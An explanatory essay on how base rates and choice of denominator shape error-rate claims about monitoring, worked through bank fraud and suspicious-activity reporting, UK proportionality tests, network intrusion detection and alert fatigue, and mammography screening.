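# Base rates and denominators in judging whether AI monitoring is proportionate

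## What is counted, and what proportionality asks

Automated monitoring uses machines to check a large number of items for the few that matter, such as a stolen card among payments, a wanted face in a crowd, or an attack in a network's logs. Banks, hospitals, police forces and security agencies all use it, and AI companies now use it on their users' conversations and their own AI agents' actions. Every such system makes mistakes, so people who argue about whether one is justified tend to argue about its error rate. Much of their disagreement comes from the denominator, because one side divides the mistakes by everything the system checked and the other divides them by the warnings it raised. Lawyers judge the same systems by proportionality, the requirement that an intrusion be suitable, necessary and not excessive for a legitimate aim, and they need several different counts to do so.

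### One system, two headlines

Suppose a payments company has a million customers and uses a program to check every account once for one kind of fraud. A hundred customers are committing it. The program flags 1,090 accounts, and investigators look into all of them and find 90 fraudsters and 1,000 innocent people. The program misses the other ten fraudsters.

The program makes 1,010 mistakes, of which 1,000 are false alarms and 10 are misses. The company divides them by the million accounts and announces that its program is 99.9% accurate. A newspaper divides the false alarms by the 1,090 flagged accounts and reports that 92% of the people flagged were innocent. Both calculations are correct, but the company's figure depends very little on the quality of the program. A program that never flagged anyone would make only 100 mistakes and be 99.99% accurate.

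A *scan* is one automatic check of one item, here an account. An *alert* is a scan result that the system marks for attention. Many systems give each item a score and raise an alert when the score passes a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless items. A *confirmed threat* is an alert that later investigation shows to be what the system is meant to detect. The *funnel* is the sequence of counts from scans through alerts, human reviews, confirmed threats and actions taken to harms prevented. Each rate is one of these counts divided by another.

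| Rate | Fraction | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | real threats ÷ everything scanned | 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Detection rate (also sensitivity, recall) | real threats that raise an alert ÷ all real threats | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | harmless items that raise an alert ÷ all harmless items | 1,000 ÷ 999,900 = 0.1% |
| Precision (also positive predictive value) | right alerts ÷ all alerts | 90 ÷ 1,090 = 8.3% |
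| False share of alerts | wrong alerts ÷ all alerts | 1,000 ÷ 1,090 = 91.7% |

The false positive rate and the false share of alerts have similar names and the same numerator, the thousand people wrongly flagged. Here they differ by a factor of about 900 because the first is a share of everyone who should not be flagged, while the second is a share of everyone who is.

The example simplifies the problem by stipulating that there are a hundred fraudsters. A real company that investigates every alert learns its precision, but to learn the detection rate or the base rate, it must also search the accounts that raised no alert. With ten fraudsters left among 998,910 accounts, an auditor would have to check about 100,000 of them to expect to find one. Harms prevented are even harder to count because the number depends on what would have happened without the program.

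### What an alert is worth

Precision follows from three of the other quantities. Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*. Real threats make up a fraction *b* of all scans, and a fraction *d* of those raise an alert, so right alerts come to *bd* of all scans. Harmless items make up the remaining 1 − *b*, and wrong alerts come to *f*(1 − *b*). Precision is the right alerts over all the alerts:

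precision = *bd* / (*bd* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

The payments company's program has a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate, but the share of its alerts that are correct depends on the base rate of fraud. If it screens a million people and 1 in 100 is a fraudster, it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudsters and 990 of the 990,000 honest people, so about 90% of its 9,990 alerts are correct. If 1 in 100,000 is a fraudster, the same program flags nine of the ten fraudsters and about 1,000 of the 999,990 honest people, so 9 of its 1,009 alerts are correct, a little under 0.9%.

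The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of judging an alert by the system's accuracy while ignoring how rare the target is. Someone hears that a program catches nine fraudsters in ten and wrongly flags only one honest customer in a thousand, and concludes that a flagged customer is almost certainly a fraudster. This confuses the chance of an alert given fraud with the chance of fraud given an alert. In *The Firm's Bayes Problem*, the blogger wildetruth gives a money-laundering example in which a filter correctly classifies 95% of suspicious transactions and 95% of innocent ones. If it screens a million transactions, of which 1 in 5,000 is suspicious, it raises 50,180 alerts, and 99.6% of them are wrong. The 1 in 5,000 rate is assumed for illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it.

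When the target is rare, better detection hardly improves precision. In the 1-in-100,000 case, a program that caught all ten fraudsters would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would help much more, making 9 of 109 alerts correct, or 8%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, roughly the base rate multiplied by the detection rate.

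Treating a low-precision alert as worthless is the opposite mistake. An alert multiplies the odds that someone is a fraudster by *d*/*f*, here 900. In the rare case, a flagged person's chance of being a fraudster rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, and an investigator has 1,009 accounts to search instead of a million, with nine of the ten fraudsters among them. That is a decent reason to look at an account again, but not to freeze it. The minimum precision needed to justify an action depends on how much harm it does when the alert is wrong and how much it prevents when the alert is right.

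### Small errors, many scans

The example so far has one scan per person, and most monitoring repeats. Let *q* be the chance that one scan of a harmless person raises a false alert. The chance that it does not is 1 − *q*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent scans without a false alert is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of at least one false alert is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

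With *q* at 0.1% and one scan a day, an honest customer has a 31% chance of at least one false alert within a year and about a two-thirds chance within three years.

The formula works across people as well as across days. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) applies it to a system that checks each resident of a city against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as places visited or payments made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute. The threshold is less strict than it looks, because any 15 of the thousand will do and an innocent person matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35, but the chance of matching any 15 or more is 0.0226%, which means about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

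Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. This standard is so strict that almost any system applied to a whole population will fail it. Whether 226 false alerts are too many depends on whether the system also produces two thousand correct alerts or only two.

All this assumes that errors are independent, and they often are not. If *q* is held fixed, positive correlation between people lowers the chance of at least one false alert below the formula's value, although Pollanen treats it as a further danger that raises the chance. In the extreme case, whatever triggers a false alert for one honest customer triggers one for all of them, so on any given day there is a 0.1% chance of a million false alerts and otherwise there are none. The average, *nq*, is still 1,000 a day, but the alerts are bunched together, which matters a good deal to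 whoever has to staff the review team. Pollanen is right to worry about correlation among a single person's attributes, because it raises *q* itself. Someone who works nights in a high-crime district will match many location attributes at once, so 15 matches are less of a coincidence.

The number of people affected by false alerts also depends on how correlated the errors are. Scanning a million honest customers daily at a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 365,000 false alerts in a year. If the errors are independent, they fall on about 306,000 different people, most of whom get one. If the program flags the same 1,000 customers every day, each of them gets 365 alerts and nobody else gets any, even though the rate per scan is the same. Real systems probably lie somewhere between the two, since an account that looks odd on Monday will usually look odd on Tuesday.

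### A funnel from American banking

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks send two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank files a currency transaction report automatically when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A suspicious activity report takes some judgement. Typically, software scans transactions and raises alerts, staff review the alerts, and the bank reports what still looks suspicious.

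The Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey, *Getting to Effectiveness*, provides counts for part of this process. It asked 19 of the institute's member banks about their work in 2017.

| Stage of the funnel | Count |
|---|---|
| Transactions scanned | not given |
| Alerts reviewed | about 16 million |
| Suspicious activity reports filed | over 640,000 |
| Reports that led to an inquiry from law enforcement | median of 4%, at banks that record inquiries |
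| Confirmed crimes | not given |
| Harms prevented | not given |

Reports came to 4% of alerts, but more than 4% of alerts may have contributed to a report, because several alerts about one customer can end up in a single report. The survey also does not support multiplying the two 4% figures to conclude that one alert in 625 interests the police. The second figure is a median across banks, not a share of all reports, and it leaves out every bank that keeps no record of inquiries.

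Neither figure measures precision, the share of flags that point to real crime. A bank employee may close an alert about a real crime by mistake, and a report that nobody follows up may also describe one. The 4% therefore doesn't support wildetruth's inference that 90–95% of the people the banks flagged were probably innocent. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank, by reading it in FinCEN's database. According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, agencies searched that database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, and more than 72% of the personnel surveyed at six federal agencies had used bank reports in investigations. So the 4% probably understates how often reports are used.

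Banks also screen payments and accounts against US sanctions lists, and the same Bank Policy Institute survey gives the median rate of true matches as 0.00004%, or four in ten million. The survey's wording leaves the denominator unclear, and the figure's meaning depends on it. If the rate is a share of everything screened, it is close to a base rate and mostly shows that sanctioned people are rare. If it is a share of the possible matches the software flagged, it is the software's precision, which would be very low.

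The volume has grown since. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and 21.5 million cash reports. John Court, general counsel of the Bank Policy Institute, told Congress that banks file too many reports because they risk punishment for omitting one (*Testimony of John Court*, 2026). In the terms of the funnel, misses hurt the party that sets the threshold much more than false alarms do. The argument is plausible, though the institute represents large banks, which would like to file less.

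Critics and defenders of the system now draw opposite conclusions from the same year's data. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, uses the number of reports filed as the denominator. Tax investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began only an estimated 275 criminal cases from those 28.7 million reports. The IRS (2026) uses the number of its own investigations as the denominator. Almost 89% of those investigations had a bank report on the main subject, and 11.7% began with one.

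Both headlines need qualifying. Anthony estimates 2,631 IRS investigations for the year, and 11.7% of that is about 308. The figure of 275 matches the cases that began with a suspicious activity report and leaves out those that began with a cash report. It also covers a single agency, while the denominator covers reports available to hundreds of agencies, and three-quarters of those reports are cash reports, which involve no suspicion. As for the IRS's headline, a report on the main subject may have contributed nothing to the investigation, because any shop that banks a lot of cash will collect reports, guilty or not.

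FinCEN publishes FBI figures that include both kinds of fraction. Subjects of five FBI programmes appeared in roughly 20,000 suspicious activity reports, about 0.4% of the year's total, while 38.8% of active investigations in the bureau's complex financial crime programme had a link to a suspicious activity or cash report. The first fraction resembles precision and the second resembles a detection rate. The first can be tiny while the second is large because there are millions of reports and only thousands of cases. The resemblance is loose because neither fraction includes crimes that investigators never noticed.

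Cash reports show the same split. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) estimates that 96% of law enforcement agencies with direct access used the reports, but agencies used FinCEN's main portal to open only about 5.4% of the 167 million filed over ten years. It is also unclear what counts as using a report. Some agencies told GAO they had trouble deciding, and an investigator can read the key fields in a list of search results without opening the report.

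### The four steps of proportionality

None of these fractions settles whether the monitoring is justified. In Britain, a public authority that interferes with a right such as privacy generally has to show that the interference is proportionate. Courts test this in four steps, considering whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to the aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. The UK Supreme Court gave the leading statement of this test in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) and repeated it in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). The Court of Appeal applied it to police facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).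 American courts do not judge bank reports this way, but the bank figures still help show what evidence each step requires.

The **legitimate aim** step concerns the harm, so it depends on how many frauds or attacks happen and how bad they are, as measured from outside the system. The 99.9% figure has no bearing on it. The aim can be legitimate even if the base rate is low, because a rare harm can be serious.

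**Suitability.** A rational connection requires that alerts pick out threats better than chance, which means the detection rate must be higher than the false positive rate. When the two are equal, precision equals the base rate, and the operator might as well flag accounts at random. The payments company's program passes this test easily, even though 92% of its alerts are wrong. A similar issue partly decided *Bank Mellat*. The Treasury had ordered the whole financial sector to stop dealing with one Iranian bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The court held by five to four that this was irrational and disproportionate, because the risk was no different at comparable banks that the Treasury had left alone. A trait that harmless people share with dangerous ones doesn't justify singling anyone out. Suitability also depends on whether the program prevents harm,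 and one that finds fraud after the money has gone may prevent little, even if it confirms many threats.

**Necessity.** The relevant count is the number of confirmed threats that a milder measure would have missed, not the total. If the payments company could have found 80 of its 90 fraudsters by scanning only new accounts, scanning everybody else found the other ten. But the milder measure must not "unacceptably compromise" the aim, in Lord Reed's wording of this step, which the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out.

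Few monitoring systems publish such figures, but some exist for cash reports. GAO estimates that 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead of cash reports (64% of all agencies with similar efficiency, the other 26% with less). It also estimates that raising the $10,000 limit in line with inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% a year. The IRS answers that in nearly half of the investigations it opened, the main subject had a cash report for under $20,000, which a higher limit would have removed. This is the right sort of evidence, but it is incomplete because the same person may also have had larger cash reports or a suspicious activity report. Anthony also makes what amounts to a necessity argument, that if most reports help only after investigators suspect someone, investigators could get the same records with a warrant.

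**Fair balance.** The last step weighs how severe the consequences are for those affected, so it requires counting people as well as alerts and knowing what happens to those people. A thousand honest customers lose little if their accounts are reviewed without their ever hearing about it, but they may miss their rent if their accounts are frozen for a month. If the same thousand are affected every month, the average per scan will not show it. Precision helps decide what the company may do to one flagged person on the basis of an alert. The number of people wrongly flagged, multiplied by what each of them suffers, is weighed against the harms prevented. People disagree about whether to also count the 998,910 customers who were scanned but never flagged, and including them can decide the result in a system with few alerts.

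## Intrusion detection on computer networks

An intrusion detection system scans activity on a computer or network and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. A false alert mostly burdens the analyst who has to investigate it, whereas an error in a bank's software may harm a customer. Low precision therefore wastes analysts' time at first, and later leads them to stop reading the alerts.

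### Axelsson's calculation

The field still cites the argument in Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which he revised as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagines a small office with a few tens of Unix workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The machines write about a million audit records a day, each logging a single action such as opening a file. Axelsson assumes two attempted intrusions a day and estimates, from an earlier study of the traces attacks leave, that each affects ten records.

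So 20 records in a million belong to an attack, a base rate of 0.002%. Axelsson then treats each block of ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks, and leaves the base rate unchanged. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 raises one false alert a day. If it also catches both attacks, its precision, the share of its alerts that are real, is two-thirds. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, it averages 1.4 correct alerts a day and its precision is 58%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises a hundred false alerts a day and at most two correct ones, so its precision is about 2%.

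These figures match Axelsson's, except that the 1999 version misprints two-thirds as "0.66%". With a 70% detection rate, most alerts are real only if the false positive rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

The inputs are less certain than the arithmetic. Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective, and the result depends a good deal on the assumption of ten records per attack. If each attack left a single record and the detector judged records one at a time, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce ten false alerts a day and two correct ones, so precision would be 17% even if the detector caught every attack.

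### Why he blamed false alarms

As with rare fraud, better detection helps little. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% lifts precision only from 58% to 67%, while cutting false alarms tenfold at 70% detection lifts it to 93%. Axelsson also calculates that an event that raises no alert is harmless with a probability above 99.99%, even if the detector catches nothing, because almost every event is harmless. He concludes that such systems are limited more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognise attacks. He therefore wants false alarms compared with the number of intrusions the system should catch, rather than with the number of false alarms that could have happened.

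The point about silence holds only when events are counted individually. A detector that never raised an alert would miss both of the office's daily attacks, so no day without alerts would be safe. Axelsson shows what limits the credibility of an alert, which is only part of what limits the system's usefulness.

Axelsson also considers how many false alerts the officer will tolerate. Suppose the officer has time for 100 a day. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 stays within that limit, but only 2% of the alerts would then be real, and Axelsson expects that nobody would bother to respond. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relies on research on control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggests that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. He also repeats old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working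 hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Security staff now call this *alert fatigue*. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) measures it partly by the share of alerts that nobody reaches a decision on, and still names the base-rate problem as a main cause. The evidence from control rooms is only an analogy, though, and Axelsson asked for more research on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate.

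In 1999 Stefan Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. By 2000 he had compared that target with published tests and was less sure it was out of reach. Systems that flag unusual behaviour missed it by a factor of ten or more, but the best system that looked for known attack patterns came close in a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. In that evaluation, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new.

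### Records, sessions, users and days

Axelsson's detector looks quite different if we count users or days. Suppose it detects 70% of attacks and raises one false alert a day in an office with 24 user accounts, and the day's two attacks each come through a different account.

| Unit | Scans a day | Attacks among them | Base rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 100,000 | 2 | 0.002% | 0.001% | 58% |
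| User account | 24 | 2 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 58% |
| Whole day | 1 | 1 | 100% | no harmless days | 100% |

The detector is the same in every row. A vendor could correctly advertise its false positive rate as 0.001%, and a critic could correctly object that it is 4.5%.

Precision is the same in the first two rows because each attack and each false alarm produces one alert. If the detector raised a separate alert for each of an attack's ten records, but still only one for each false alarm, it would produce 14 correct alerts and one false one a day. Precision would rise to 93%, even though the detector caught no more attacks.

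McHugh (2000), in a critique of the DARPA evaluation, argued that the right unit is the data a system examines before making each decision. That unit is the packet for a program that inspects packets (the small blocks in which data crosses a network) one at a time, and the session for a program that follows a whole connection. The evaluators had scored every system by session, which he thought would bias the results for systems that use a different unit. He also objected to reporting false alarms per day, because that figure depends on the amount of traffic as well as the quality of the detector.

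Later accounts of the evaluation give daily traffic figures that differ by a factor of ten. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, report 43 attacks in 660,000 sessions in one day, while Axelsson gives 66,000 events a day. A false positive rate of 0.015% would mean 99 false alerts a day with the larger figure and about 10 with the smaller.

McHugh's rule works well for comparing detectors. But an employer deciding whether to lock accounts needs the count by user, and a manager deciding how many analysts to hire needs it by day.

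### What security teams record

Large organisations send their alerts to a security operations centre, a team that investigates them. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) reports about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents over 390 days for two customers of a commercial centre. That is roughly 77,000 alerts a day and one incident every nine days. The total includes alerts from rules that the centre had already suppressed, so the analysts did not face all of them. The centre counted an event as an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded.

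The precision of an intrusion detection system, meaning the share of its alerts that are confirmed threats, depends as much on what counts as a confirmed threat as on the unit counted. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 115.6 million alerts from four years at an American supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% were linked to successful attacks, but at least 27% came from real attacks that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matched its pattern but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Precision is therefore 0.01% if a confirmed threat means a successful break-in, and at least 27% if it means any attack. The 0.01% figure also can't be converted directly into a number of attacks, because one break-in through a badly configured database set off more than a thousand alerts.

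Data from the same centre suggest that false alarms are not the only limit on intrusion detection. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in those four years. The detection rate was therefore at most 64%, which is a serious weakness whatever the precision, although 11 attacks is a small sample.

The share of alerts that are false can also be uninformative. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, obtained 24.5 million alerts from about five weeks at an educational institution, and none related to a security incident. Because there was no incident to find, the false share would have been 100% for any detector that raised alerts, however good.

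*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts at a large internet company still have hundreds of high-priority alerts a day to investigate after filtering, though elsewhere it says thousands. Each alert takes an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or a day's work for about nine people.

### Living with a low base rate

Ulvila and Gaffney answer Axelsson by assigning a cost to each kind of error. If ignoring a real intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm, responding is the better choice whenever more than one alert in 501 is real. Analysts would therefore do better to respond even in Axelsson's example, where 2% of alerts are real. For the DARPA traffic, Ulvila and Gaffney find that the setting with the lowest expected cost has a detection rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 0.015%, fifteen times Axelsson's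 limit. About 24% of its alerts would be real. Missed attacks account for about 98% of the expected cost at that setting, whereas Axelsson concluded that false alarms are what limit the system. The ratio of 500 is an illustration, and the method assumes that analysts keep responding properly to alerts that are usually wrong, which Axelsson doubted.

Combining alerts is meant to make each one more believable. In Axelsson's office, an alert from a poor detector, with 70% detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, has a 1.4% chance of being real. If a second, independent detector with the same rates flags the same event, the chance rises to 91%. However, only 49% of attacks would trigger both detectors, and in practice the same harmless oddity often triggers both.

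Many centres use a looser version called risk-based alerting, which scores alerts by what else is happening on the same machine. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test, on eight datasets. The scores combined the severity of the rule, the number and variety of alerts that clustered together, and how rare or regular each kind of alert was. The researchers measured the chance that a real alert ranks above a false one, which is 0.5 when alerts are ordered at random. The combined score averaged 0.92, against 0.72 for sorting by severity alone.

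When a second system ranks the alerts from a first, the alerts are what it scans, so its base rate is the first system's precision, the share of alerts caused by real attacks. In these datasets that base rate ranged from about 0.5% to 98%. Uetz and colleagues left out a dataset in which the attack caused only two of 130,000 alerts, because the results would have been unstable. The test therefore provides the least evidence about the conditions that worried Axelsson, in which attacks are very rare.

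AI agents that investigate alerts face the same difficulty. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Five common designs each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, often because the agents took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. A new design, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, missed 3.1% and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

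That works out at about 12 false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts, and a precision of 95%. But 18% of the alerts in the test were real. If the error rates stayed the same and only 0.01% were real, as at the supercomputing centre, fewer than 1% of the alerts passed on would be real. The test was also easier than it looks. Two rules that never fired on harmless activity produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so anyone who knew this could have identified those 220 by rule number alone.

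An analyst can wait for evidence from later sessions instead of using a second detector. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is a hacker, and the detector raises an alert in 70% of hackers' sessions and 1% of other users' sessions. After one alert, the user has a 6.5% chance of being a hacker. A second alert in the next session raises that chance to 83%, while a session without an alert lowers it to 2%. These figures again assume that errors are independent.

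Waiting gives a real intruder more time, so the length of the wait matters. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) derives the waiting time that balances the two costs. That optimum is hard to apply in many situations, so the paper also proposes a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, the rule did better than common practices such as acting after a fixed number of alerts. Risk-based alerting also depends on waiting. The average of 0.92 came from scores that used alerts from before and after the one being scored. With only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75.

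Filtering first can mean two things, and only one of them helps. McHugh imagined a detector that discards all traffic of a type for which it has no rules, and asked, "Is this legitimate?" The detector raises exactly the same alerts as before, so its precision doesn't change. Its false positive rate goes up, because the harmless items it used to pass are no longer in the denominator.

Switching off noisy rules can raise the share of alerts that come from attacks. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues added 616 alerts from ten replayed attacks to their 24.5 million, then removed the alerts from rules that the centre's staff had later suppressed. With the most aggressive filter, the share of attack alerts rose from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 100. But a suppressed rule may be the only one that would have caught an incident. The time since a rule was last updated is a poor guide to whether it is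 dispensable, since 10 of the 42 incidents that Teuwen and Zambon studied came to light only through rules that nobody had updated for more than two years.

A gentler remedy is to limit how often a rule can raise an alert. For example, one rule looks for a software label that some malware uses, and a single harmless program with the same label triggers it with every web request. Allowing one alert per machine in a given period removes most of the repeated alerts and still flags the machine.

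### When attackers respond

All these calculations hold the base rate fixed, as if attacks occurred independently of the defences against them. Attackers can read commercial detection rules and, as Axelsson noted, the more skilled ones will vary their methods to avoid them, so a detection rate measured on last year's attacks will tend to overstate how well the system detects current ones.

Attackers may also respond to a detector by going elsewhere. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005) models a firm and a hacker who each respond to the other. The firm gains from a detector only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on what the hacker stands to gain and lose. The gain then comes from deterrence rather than detection. This is a theoretical result, but it complicates any judgement based on precision. If Axelsson's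 perfect detector deterred nine attackers in ten, the office would face one attack every five days instead of two a day, but would still get one false alert a day. Successful deterrence would therefore reduce precision from 67% to 17%.

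## Cancer screening

Few security teams can say how much harm their alerts prevent. Medical researchers have tried for decades to measure the harm prevented by cancer screening, which tests people without symptoms to find tumours early. In the terms used so far, a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is a scan, a recall for further tests is an alert, and a cancer confirmed by biopsy is a confirmed threat. The bodies that decide whether to offer screening consider all these counts, but they most want to know how many deaths screening prevents among the people invited.

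### Why a good test is not enough

*Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), a monograph published by the World Health Organization (WHO), set out ten criteria that are still the usual starting point for deciding whether to screen for a disease. According to *Chapter 9 Screening*, from a textbook by Canada's medical faculties (AFMC), the WHO wanted criteria because screening looks attractive but can waste resources and even do harm.

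Only one of the ten criteria, that there should be a suitable test, is mainly about the test's quality. Several of the others, as listed in the British public health textbook HealthKnowledge, concern what happens after a positive result. Doctors should understand how the disease develops from hidden to obvious, and should have an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost of finding cases, including diagnosis and treatment, should be balanced against spending on medical care as a whole. The test should also be acceptable to the population. A very accurate test can fail all of these criteria, for example if nobody knows which of the tumours it finds are dangerous.

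The criteria do not explicitly require proof that screening saves lives, but it is hard to know whom to treat without evidence about what treatment achieves. *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for policymakers from the WHO Regional Office for Europe, covers test performance and programme outcomes separately.

### Mammography per 1,000 women

The NHS (2023) tells women invited to breast screening that about 4 in 100 of those screened are called back for more tests, and that about one of those four has cancer. Screening 1,000 women once therefore produces about 40 recalls and finds about 10 cancers, so the precision of a recall is about 25%. Public Health England's *Breast screening* information sheet reports that about 3 in every 1,000 women with a normal result develop breast cancer before their next appointment. That suggests screening detects about 10 in 13 cancers, or 77%, although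 some of the later cancers may not have existed on the day of the scan.

These figures don't measure whether the women are better off. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2024), which advises family doctors, compiled a table of the evidence on deaths by age group. An earlier version of the table, also from 2024, covers the harms.

| Per 1,000 women aged 50–59, over ten years | Number | Evidence |
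|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more imaging, no cancer | 286–366 | Canadian screening data |
| Had a biopsy, no cancer | 34–46 | Canadian screening data |
| Diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them | about 1.9 | randomised trials |
| Breast cancer deaths averted | 0.5 | randomised trials |

The ranges depend on whether women start screening at 50 or at 40. Recalls are far more common than in the English figures, partly because they accumulate over repeated tests.

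The *number needed to screen* is the number of people who must be offered screening over a stated period to avert one death. It equals one divided by the reduction in risk. For women in their fifties, that is 1 ÷ 0.0005, or 2,000 women over ten years. Using the task force's other figures, it works out at about 3,700 for women in their forties, 1,540 for those in their sixties and 1,090 for those aged 70 to 74. At the rates in the table, screening enough women in their fifties to avert one death also leads to roughly 570 to 730 recalls and 70 to 90 biopsies of women without cancer, and about four unnecessary cancer diagnoses.

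Mammography looks more effective when the deaths it prevents are given as a percentage of breast cancer deaths rather than per 1,000 women. The trials found that it cuts breast cancer mortality by about 15%. If that 15% equals half a death per 1,000 women over a decade, about 3.3 women in 1,000 would die of breast cancer in that time without screening, and about 2.8 would die with it.

The number needed to screen is much lower over a longer period. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Final Recommendation Statement* on breast cancer relies partly on computer models of women who are screened every two years from age 40 to 74. With newer three-dimensional mammograms, the models project 8.2 deaths averted per 1,000 women over a lifetime, so about 122 women must be screened to avert one death. For the same 1,000 women, they also project 1,376 false-positive recalls, more than one per woman,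 and 14 unnecessary diagnoses. Both 122 and 2,000 can be right, because the models cover more years of screening, follow women for life and assume that nobody misses an appointment.

The Canadian task force also set thresholds for the outcomes, apparently to mark when an effect is large enough to matter. For women in their fifties, screening only just reaches the lower of two thresholds for deaths averted (0.5 and 1 per 1,000). Recalls and biopsies exceed their thresholds (150 and 15), but unnecessary diagnoses do not exceed theirs (5). Whether screening is worthwhile depends on how a woman weighs a small chance of avoiding death against a large chance of a worrying few weeks.

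### Correct findings that help nobody

The unnecessary diagnoses in the table are cases of *overdiagnosis*, the detection of a real disease that would never have caused health problems if left undetected. Some tumours grow very slowly or not at all, and some patients die of something else first. Treatment can't help these people, but they still have surgery, radiotherapy or drug treatment, and spend years as cancer patients.

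Doctors generally cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed. A treated patient who remains well may have been cured or may never have been in danger. Breast screening commonly finds ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that line a milk duct but have not spread beyond it. The US Preventive Services Task Force says it is unknown what proportion of these cases are overdiagnosed.

Overdiagnosis makes a screening programme look better on most of the usual measures. Suppose a new machine finds 14 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 10, and the four extra cancers are all harmless. If recalls rise from 40 to 44, precision rises from 25% to 32%. If each machine misses three cancers, the apparent detection rate rises from 77% (10 in 13) to 82% (14 in 17). The number of confirmed cases rises by 40%. Yet the new machine saves no additional lives, and four more women receive treatment they did not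 need.

Similarly, some real attacks on computer systems would fail even if nobody detected them. An analyst who confirms one may not have prevented any harm.

Survival figures can also mislead. Suppose a woman has a cancer that will kill her at 70 whatever doctors do. If she notices a lump at 67, she survives for three years after her diagnosis. If screening finds the cancer at 63, she survives for seven. She now meets the usual benchmark of five-year survival, but she still dies at 70 and has spent four more years knowing that she is ill. This apparent gain in survival, which comes only from earlier diagnosis, is called *lead-time bias*. Overdiagnosis inflates survival figures further, because people with harmless tumours nearly all survive.

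A randomised trial avoids both problems by randomly assigning people to screening or no screening and counting the deaths in each group. Researchers measure everyone's survival from the day of assignment, so an earlier diagnosis doesn't lengthen it. Overdiagnosed patients can't make the screened group look healthier, because the denominator is everyone assigned to the group, not just those diagnosed. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, the unscreened group eventually has as many diagnosed cancers as the screened group, so a gap that persists for many years suggests overdiagnosis.

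The news report *Canadian study* describes a trial that followed more than 89,000 women aged 40 to 59 for up to 25 years. One group had a mammogram every year for five years and the other had none. Over the whole period, doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3,250 women in the mammography group and 3,133 in the other, and 500 and 505 of them died of it. Chance could easily produce both differences. The trial therefore gave no clear evidence that screening prevents deaths, even though women whose small cancers show up only on a mammogram generally survive longer than women with a lump that can be felt. Other trials had better results, and the 15% reduction comes from combining them.

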